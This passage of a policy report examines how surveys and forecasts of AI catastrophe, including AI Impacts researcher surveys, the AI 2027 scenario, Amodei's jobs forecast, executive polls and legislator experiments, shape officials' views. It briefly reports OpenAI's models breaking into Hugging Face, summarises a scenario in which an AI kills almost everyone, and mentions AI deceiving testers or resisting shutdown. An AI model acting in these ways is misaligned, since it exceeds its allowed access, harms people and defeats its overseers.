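| Human inability to control future advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) |

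The estimates in the second row are higher than those in the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made people think the disaster more probable. The means are also much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers, so a speaker can cite either 5% or 16% from the first row.

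Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the survey's framing inflates the danger. Many also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the result. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) even suggests a bias towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

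The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, warns that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. It cites a 2022 study that asked about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

People who cited the numbers rarely included these caveats. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that a survey had questioned more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, but only the 162 who were asked the question about control had a median of 10%. Respondents had qualified by publishing at one of two conferences,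 regardless of employer. In September 2023 Harris attended a Senate forum on AI, where he could have cited the figure to legislators, but this is hard to confirm because the meeting was closed.

Journalists dropped other qualifications. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that the researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, though the figure was 70%. Politicians may leave out the number altogether. According to MyJoyOnline, Senator Sanders told the BBC in September 2026 that only a moron would refuse to slow down when "scientists" see a chance of a cataclysm. He could have meant this survey, Hinton, or the researchers at Anthropic who had just spoken out.

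AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey that month, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that 10% of the researchers replied and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the question with the general wording was 18.3%, and the median had doubled to 10%.

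The answers changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half choose 10% or above. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general wording chose 10% or above, compared with 51% across all three wordings in the new edition.

The researchers also did not draw Sanders's conclusion. When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower, 34% chose faster and 29% chose the current speed. More of them worried about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Portfolio also cites a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with a median of 10%, since people can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

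The new edition of the survey also gave readers more than one date to choose from. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date was 2098. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this gap, which has appeared in every edition.

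The result also depends on the analysts' choices. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each answer and decide how to combine the curves. A different panel, surveyed in spring 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecast AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. That is later than 2042, even though the panel's definition excluded mainly physical jobs and so should have been easier to meet.

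### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story told month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagine an American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control.

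AI 2027 extrapolated trends in computing power and in the length of the coding tasks that AI could finish. It also drew on exercises in which people played companies and governments. It then described what seemed likely to happen next, one step at a time, until it reached an ending. A long chain of likely steps is unlikely as a whole, because any step could go differently. Kokotajlo's median date was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, but the title didn't reflect that.

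The publicity for Kokotajlo's paper made things worse. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him on 15 May 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later Douthat released an interview with Vice President Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, which covered AI among other subjects. Vance reportedly said that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

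The scenario probably got the US vice president's attention, but there is little sign that it changed his position. He had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three months earlier. *AI 2027* is also partly a story about a race with China, and a reader who already wanted to win that race could take it as encouragement.

The scenario's effect on Congress is harder to isolate. At the House hearing in June 2025, members spoke of superintelligence and machines escaping control, but people had discussed both for years. Hearing a member repeat a detail specific to the scenario, such as its timetable for AI taking over AI research, would be much better evidence of its influence.

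The authors estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised that to nearer 75%. At a steady 65% from the start, the events they predicted for December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would happen around the end of 2028. Because the authors graded their own forecast, they could choose what to measure, but they published a result that showed progress was slower than they had predicted.

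Their dates also changed. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030." In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195. An official who knew only the scenario's title would not know how unsure its lead author was.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei made his forecast in an interview rather than a study. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. He accused companies and the government of "sugar-coating" the danger. The forecast cannot be proved wrong before May 2030, when the five years end, and it may not be possible to prove it wrong even then, because he said "could".

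Within a day, the headline of Shein's *Anthropic CEO* (2025) had dropped "could" and stated that AI "Will Soon Take Nearly Half" of these jobs, although the article itself was more careful. A week later, Good Morning America's *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025) kept "could" but dropped "white-collar", which extended the forecast to shops and warehouses.

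Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were listening. It also warned that companies could regret cutting staff too early and that some were already backtracking. That summer Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. He left out Amodei's "could" and "entry-level", though he may have reached the figure independently. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says.

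Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, the Miami Herald reported. This is weak evidence that they acted on the forecast, or even that AI was doing the laid-off workers' jobs, since a company cutting staff because of poor sales may prefer to blame AI. If some employers did cut jobs because they expected AI to take over the work, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, as the sociology of expectations predicts.

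The clearest trace of the forecast in Congress is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. Hawley said that "experts" projected unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years. Those are Amodei's numbers, but Hawley didn't name him or mention that he sells the technology. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. This is a modest response to a prediction of mass unemployment, but a sensible one if the senators weren't sure they believed it, because the reports would help test the prediction.

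Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

So far the evidence on jobs is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. Stanford economists who study payroll records have found that employment among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. The Miami Herald cites a report that large technology companies hire almost 50% fewer graduates than before the pandemic, but that comparison starts years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the fall.

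These findings conflict less than they seem to. A company that stops hiring graduates adds nobody to the unemployment figures if the graduates find other work or stay at university. So Amodei could be partly right about entry-level jobs but badly wrong about unemployment.

Amodei repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026. By May he was "changing the narrative", according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

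### Whether a missed date costs credibility

To measure how a missed forecast affects a forecaster's standing with officials, a researcher would compare how they treated the forecaster before and after the miss. None of these cases allows that comparison yet. The jobs forecast runs until 2030, *AI 2027* has more than a year left, and the survey averages the views of hundreds of anonymous people, so no individual's reputation depends on it.

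Slow progress seems to give opponents an argument. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer" story had been wrong because no company had pulled away from its rivals with a self-improving AI. But he already opposed heavy regulation, so the apparent failure of the forecast may have given him a better argument without changing his mind. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls that Elon Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. His money and companies would get him a hearing in Washington whether or not he was right.

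Events seem to have mattered more than forecasters' track records. For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted catastrophe appeared to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, these people returned to the centre of the debate without anyone having to show that their earlier forecasts were accurate.

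People who issue warnings can also lose goodwill before any forecast date has passed. MyJoyOnline reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, George Arison of Grindr told some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology because of what its staff were saying in public. The investor Brad Gerstner accused Coxon of "ridiculous hyperbole", then called Amodei's proposal to slow development, published days later, "an important step forward". Neither man was judging a track record, and Gerstner may have trusted Amodei more or preferred a specific plan to a prediction of doom.

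Haas tests an epistemic community by whether its members withdraw once evidence undermines their causal beliefs. The same test applies to forecasters whose predictions turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their grades and moved their dates, but they kept campaigning. That is consistent with Haas's test, because superintelligence arriving later than they forecast does not undermine their belief that it would be dangerous. They would fail the test if they never said what evidence would undermine that belief.

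### Warnings that events cannot refute

Heidy Khlaaf objects that nobody can test the percentages. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Low probabilities are especially hard to refute. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an official thinks them equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the official's view should barely change, to a 48% chance that the first forecaster is right and a 52% chance that the second is.

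The usual reply is that forecasters also predict earlier steps, and those predictions can be tested much sooner. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and gave it at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. That order soon looked doubtful. Within nine months, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although olympiad problems, unlike new theorems, have known solutions.

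Some forecasts of disaster can also be checked fairly soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, above 10% if business continued as usual. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be about 15%. The risks overlap, so the true chance is probably higher, but five years without a catastrophe would still be evidence against the experts' estimates.

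This answers Khlaaf only in part. Intermediate predictions mostly test how fast AI improves, whereas the dispute over extinction is largely about what very capable systems would do. *AI 2027* could be right about every coding milestone and still be wrong that the AI would turn on people. A better test would be predictions about how AI systems behave as they become more capable, such as how often they deceive their testers or resist being shut down. If forecasters published such predictions, legislators could check them before the forecast date of the catastrophe.

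## Surveys of executives, directors and officials

Most company directors and legislators have never said publicly how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. They may answer a survey more frankly than they would a journalist. In September 2025, for example, Yale's School of Management surveyed 70 executives in Washington. They criticised White House policies that business leaders were reluctant to attack in public, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025). Many surveys of executives, directors and officials cover AI, but few include questions about catastrophe.

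### The Yale poll of June 2023

The best-known survey that did ask took place about two weeks after the extinction statement. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who runs Yale's institute for chief executives, polled the guests at an invitation-only online event. Egan's CNN article *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reported that 119 chief executives responded, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Of these, 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said ten, which together make up the headline 42%, or about 50 people. The other 58% said that this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

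These answers are hard to interpret. An executive who put the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly say that AI "could" destroy humanity. The reported choices also included nothing between ten years and never, so someone who thought it might happen in 30 years would have had to pick one of those. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported that 42% "expected it might" happen, which made the result sound stronger.

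The two reports contradict each other on a second question. Egan wrote that 58% of the executives said the potential catastrophe was not overstated, while Chief Executive reported that 58% said AI would not have catastrophic implications. Neither report gives the exact wording, but Chief Executive's version fits better with the rest of the poll. If Egan is right and everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the executives said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. They might have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, but a reporting error seems more likely.

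Only 13% of these executives thought AI's potential opportunity was overstated, so at least 29% must have believed that AI could destroy humanity within a decade and that its opportunity was not overstated. At the event, one chief executive after another described how their company was already using AI. Senator Blumenthal, who also attended, called for a licensing regime.

Sonnenfeld told CNN the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) wrote in Fortune that "paralyzing societal alarmism" was making it hard to see how companies really used AI. They said 200 chief executives had joined the event, so around 80 of them did not take part in the poll.

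Sonnenfeld doesn't seem to have repeated the question, so it is unclear whether executives have become more or less afraid since. There is also no earlier poll to show whether the extinction statement had worried them. Later Yale polls asked about other subjects. In June 2025, 60% of the more than 150 chief executives Yale polled thought hype about AI had not led to too much investment, according to Fortune (2025). Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* reports that in another poll, 73% said American capitalism could compete with China in the AI race.

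### AI over two years and over ten

The World Economic Forum surveys a larger and more varied group. More than 1,300 leaders and experts took part in its survey for *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which covers 33 risks. Arab News reports in *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* that "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. No other risk rises as many places between the two lists. Over ten years, only extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation rank higher.

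This suggests that respondents saw AI as a serious danger but not an urgent one. But AI rose partly because other risks fell. Confrontation between states over trade and investment, for example, is first on the two-year list but is not in the top ten on the ten-year list. Ranks also do not show how far apart the risks are, so the 30th risk may be only slightly less severe than the 20th. And "adverse outcomes" could mean mass unemployment as easily as extinction, so fifth place does not show that respondents accepted the warnings of catastrophe.

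The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) also has a third ranking, which places AI eighth among risks for 2026 itself and seems to contradict the two-year ranking. The rankings probably differ because the Forum measured different things. For 2026, it counted how many people selected each risk, and 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, were enough to put AI eighth. For the longer periods, it ranked the risks by severity, where a small worried minority presumably has less effect.

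The Forum published these results in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If the next edition keeps the same list, the two-year rank will be a good test of whether that incident made the danger seem closer to respondents.

### How the wording changes the answer

Depending on which survey question an executive answers, a journalist could report that she fears extinction from AI or that she doesn't worry about AI, without any change in her beliefs. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will destroy humanity within ten years and a 20% chance that hackers will halt her factories this year. If a pollster asks whether AI could destroy humanity within ten years, she says yes. If another asks her to name the main threats to her company's growth, she names cyberattacks and doesn't mention AI.

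Surveys of real executives vary in much the same way. In 2026, the consultancy KPMG asked 1,400 chief executives about threats to growth. According to People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty*, 31% named cybersecurity, 28% economic uncertainty, 26% geopolitical instability and 26% regulation. AI was not among these leading threats.

AI ranks much higher as a concern when the list consists of social and technological changes. In October and November 2025 the Conference Board, a business think tank, anonymously surveyed 1,732 executives, including 771 chief executives. *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* reports that AI was the most common answer when they were asked which of these changes would hurt their business in 2026. About 30% of chief executives and 39% of board members chose it. The Conference Board attributes this to uneven returns on investment,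 a shortage of skills and changing regulation. The percentages would therefore include respondents who fear only that their spending on AI will not pay off.

The Conference Board also polls the heads of large American companies every quarter about risks to their industries. In February 2026, 60% of the 142 who answered named AI or new technology as a top concern, the first time it had led the list, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). Axios describes a nervous stock market at the time, in which a viral report could make a share price fall sharply, so many of the executives may have been thinking about their own shares. They must have been able to choose several risks, because AI was only one percentage point ahead of geopolitical instability and cyber risk, so CIO Dive was wrong to write that 60% ranked AI as "the leading risk".

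| What the survey asked about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could destroy humanity | 119 chief executives, June 2023 | 42% said within five or ten years |
| Social and technological changes that would hurt the business | 771 chief executives worldwide, October and November 2025 | 30% named AI |
| Top risks to the executive's industry | 142 heads of large American companies, February 2026 | 60% named AI or new technology |
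| Threats to the company's growth | 1,400 chief executives, 2026 | AI not among the four leading answers |

The samples and dates in the table differ too, so wording can't explain all of the variation. The Conference Board ran both of its surveys at the end of 2025, which allows a closer comparison. In the quarterly poll, 53% named AI as a top risk to their industry. In the other survey, 38% of American chief executives expected AI to have a negative effect on their companies, according to The Conference Board's *Survey* (2026). The different questions probably explain much of the 15-percentage-point gap, though the quarterly poll covers larger companies. To measure the effect of wording properly, a pollster would have to assign the wordings at random, as AI Impacts did with researchers.

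### What directors say about their boards

In a July 2026 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), 65% of 132 board members of American public companies put AI among the top five business issues on their agendas. The next most common answers were the economy (52%), cybersecurity (43%), geopolitical volatility (38%) and regulation (27%), according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* reports that nearly half of the directors in another NACD survey, seven months earlier, had put AI in their top five. Some of the rise may be due to wording, since the earlier question was about what would affect the organisation in 2026, not what was on the agenda.

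In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), based on 772 board members around the world, shows that most directors do not discuss it at every meeting. Both results can be true, because a board that holds one long session on AI each year has set aside time for it without discussing it every time.

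Boards may discuss AI without discussing its dangers. The Boston Consulting Group found that 61% of chief executives thought their boards were rushing into AI, according to Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026). A third said their boards overestimated the human abilities that AI could replace. If these executives are right, many boards are pressing for faster adoption, which is roughly the opposite of what people who warn about AI would want. When directors rank risks, they tend to put the economy first. An economic downturn was the top risk in Diligent's *What Directors Think 2026*. Heidrick & Struggles' *2026 CEO & Board Confidence Monitor* found that AI had risen 18 points in a year but that economic uncertainty was still the most significant issue.

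Only 8% of the more than 200 American directors in Corporate Board Member's *New Research* said their board had strong AI expertise, the lowest figure for any field in the survey. AI expertise was also among the qualities they most wanted in their next appointment, and 28% chose it. Almost 40% of the chief executives in the Boston Consulting Group's survey said their boards lacked an informed view of AI. Andrew Jones, who wrote a report on the subject for the Conference Board, says in its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* that companies are still working out "what level of board fluency is needed". Company filings also list very few directors with AI expertise.

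Haas would expect uncertain boards like these to look for experts and follow their advice. Whether they hear about loss of control then depends on whom they ask, and the firms that publish these surveys are keen to advise them. Protiviti, a consultancy, and Diligent, which sells software to boards, both benefit if directors conclude that they are falling behind. Protiviti also reports that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI get higher returns from it. The causation could easily be reversed, because a board has more reason to discuss AI when the company is already making money from it.

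### Worry and spending

In the most recent poll of chief executives, the Conference Board surveyed 131 heads of Fortune 500 companies between 21 September and 5 October 2026, when the break-ins and OpenAI's pause in training were in the news. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reports that their concern about AI had risen significantly in three months, as had their concern about cybersecurity and geopolitics. Of those surveyed, 94% listed cybersecurity threats among their top concerns about AI.

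This fits the view that incidents matter more than warnings, since the models had done what hackers do. But cybersecurity was already the leading worry in the spring, when The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2 2026* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of chief executives called it a top risk. In the same poll, 56% expected AI to have only a moderate effect on their industry, an answer that someone who believed superintelligence was a few years away would be unlikely to give.

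Most of the executives kept to their spending plans in the autumn despite their concern. Peck also cites a KPMG survey in which 89% of American chief executives expected to employ more people over the next three years as AI created business opportunities. They evidently didn't believe Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment, or they thought the jobs would disappear at other companies. In KPMG's global survey, the share who called AI a top investment priority rose from 71% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to People Matters' *AI, cybersecurity and talent gaps dominate CEOs' business priorities in 2026*. Two-thirds expected the pace of AI regulation to become a barrier to their company's success, which could mean that rules were coming either too fast or too slowly.

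These surveys show no sign that concern about AI reduced spending on it. They can't rule out smaller effects, such as a company buying the same system but adding more safeguards. KPMG found, for instance, that 45% of chief executives had increased their investment in cybersecurity, but the threat of ordinary hacking would be enough to explain that.

### Members of Parliament and local officials

The polling company YouGov surveyed British members of Parliament in May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports a sample of 108 MPs, about a sixth of the House of Commons.

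Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% of the MPs surveyed felt optimistic about AI and that 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, and 69% lacked confidence in them, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*. A government white paper had just left AI to those regulators. Because 6% of the sample is only six or seven people, the difference between Conservative members (7%) and Labour members (6%) is not meaningful.

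The members may have doubted regulators because they thought the regulators had too few staff or knew too little about chatbots, so their doubts don't show that they feared a catastrophe. Their views on particular uses of AI were fairly ordinary. DIGIT reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums, while 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam.

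YouGov does not seem to have published a later wave, and the 2024 general election replaced many of the members. The list of 100 or so parliamentarians who support ControlAI's statement can't substitute for a newer survey, because it doesn't show what the others think. Even a good sample would be a poor guide to votes, since a member of Parliament risks much less by answering a pollster than by voting against the party.

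Change over time is easier to study among American local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, which allows a comparison of officials' views across the period when the warnings became famous. ChatGPT also became famous in that period, so any change in their views may have had causes other than the warnings.

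## Experiments on legislators and voters

Surveys before and after a famous warning can show that officials changed their minds, but not why. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who receives which message, so the groups differ only by chance in everything else, such as party or prior interest in AI. A large difference afterwards therefore probably comes from the message. Few experiments of this kind concern AI, and most of them test ordinary citizens.

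### Emails to state legislators

The main exception is an experiment that began in late 2021. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 of them, to test whether stories get politicians' attention as effectively as expert information does.

Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three emails came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and the other about ethics and society. All invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked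 on the material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Compared with the control email, emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28%, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. The ethical version did as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so the number of extra offices engaged depends on how many engaged with the control email. If 50 in every 1,000 did, 64 would have engaged with expert information and 67 with a story, gains of 14 and 17. If 100 did, the gains would be 28 and 34. Roughly 2,400 offices received each kind of email, so at the lower rate stories would have led expert information by only about seven offices. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the two worked about equally well.

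In Haas's theory, officials without settled views are the most open to experts. The results partly fit this, since legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage. But they engaged with stories as readily as with expertise, and Schiff and Schiff could not randomly assign AI laws to states, so other differences between the states may explain the result. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information were the hardest to reach.

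The experiment took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when an email about AI was still a novelty in many offices. A legislator in 2026 has probably heard a good deal about AI already, so one more story may have less effect. The stories Schiff and Schiff give as examples, about the arrest and the growing competition with China, are also not warnings of catastrophe. The experiment measured attention through clicks, some possibly made by aides, and did not track how the legislators voted.

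In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment testing whether briefings change legislators' positions on bills. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern state legislature, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each of them on four of the bills, chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions in about 300 cases where he had briefed them on a bill with their positions in about 900 cases where he had not. ControlAI's briefings in Britain had no randomly chosen comparison group. A campaign with as many meetings as ControlAI's could use Zelizer's method to learn whether hearing about loss of control changes what a legislator does.

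### The distraction argument

Some critics object that warnings of extinction draw attention away from other issues. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, quotes and disputes this passage. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

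Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this complaint into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
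- Politicians focus their bills on AI systems that do not exist yet.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

Swoboda and colleagues largely reject the claims that warnings of catastrophe bring AI companies money and power and that such warnings distract from current harms. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the sharp rise in generative AI investment after 2022 better than warnings do. Executives were also powerful in debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the dangers, so their power in AI policy probably comes from their money. Companies also worry about current failures that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the inaccurate and biased pictures made by its Gemini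 model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, because concern about one danger of AI can lead people to look at others. They concede that some trade-offs could exist. For instance, removing bias from training data may be urgent for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless for someone worried about extinction.

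Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper's reasoning needs careful checking. The replies about investment and executives are good. The reply about politicians is weaker because it shows only that they dealt with both kinds of harm. They might have done more about present harms if they had not spent so much time on the catastrophic-risk bill, which Newsom vetoed.

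The conclusion could still be true if the first premise is false, because talk of extinction could distract people without having any of the four effects. For example, if a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends two on loss of control, it has eight left for discrimination, fraud and everything else, whatever investors and executives are doing.

### A test on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect of such warnings on ordinary people. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.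 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, but the question's wording also included how likely it was to do so. To avoid mixing the two, participants in the second experiment separately rated each outcome's likelihood over ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

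The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass the usual 5% standard by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore also report results corrected for the number of tests, and "significant" here means significant after that correction.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
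|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not asked | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, narrowly not significant | +0.11, not significant |

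The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, raising the average by a quarter of a point on a five-step scale, as if one reader in four had moved up one step. Even this result depends a little on the scale. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10 for the same question, the increase was no longer significant after the correction.

Only one figure in the table supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. It included only Americans, though, while half the participants in the second were British, so it cannot rule out a distraction effect on British readers. Overall, the evidence is still clearly against the claim that a few alarming headlines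 make people care less about bias or misinformation. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

It is harder to say whether years of alarming coverage would have the same effect, because participants answered soon after reading five headlines. They could also raise one rating without lowering any other, so the experiment did not test how they would divide limited attention between risks such as deepfakes and extinction.

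Legislators have to choose which issues to take up, so these results leave the distraction argument open in the case that matters most for this report. A senator may care about both extinction and discrimination but have time for only one hearing. An experiment to test the argument would need to make people choose. Researchers could give legislative aides an article about either extinction or present harms, then ask them to divide ten hearing days among a list of AI topics. If the aides who read about extinction gave fewer days to present harms, that would be evidence of distraction.

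### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have believed warnings of extinction but done nothing about them, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, whose survey of five countries in June 2025 had found that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

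Their main evidence is a test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times, alongside varying sets of other messages.

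Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

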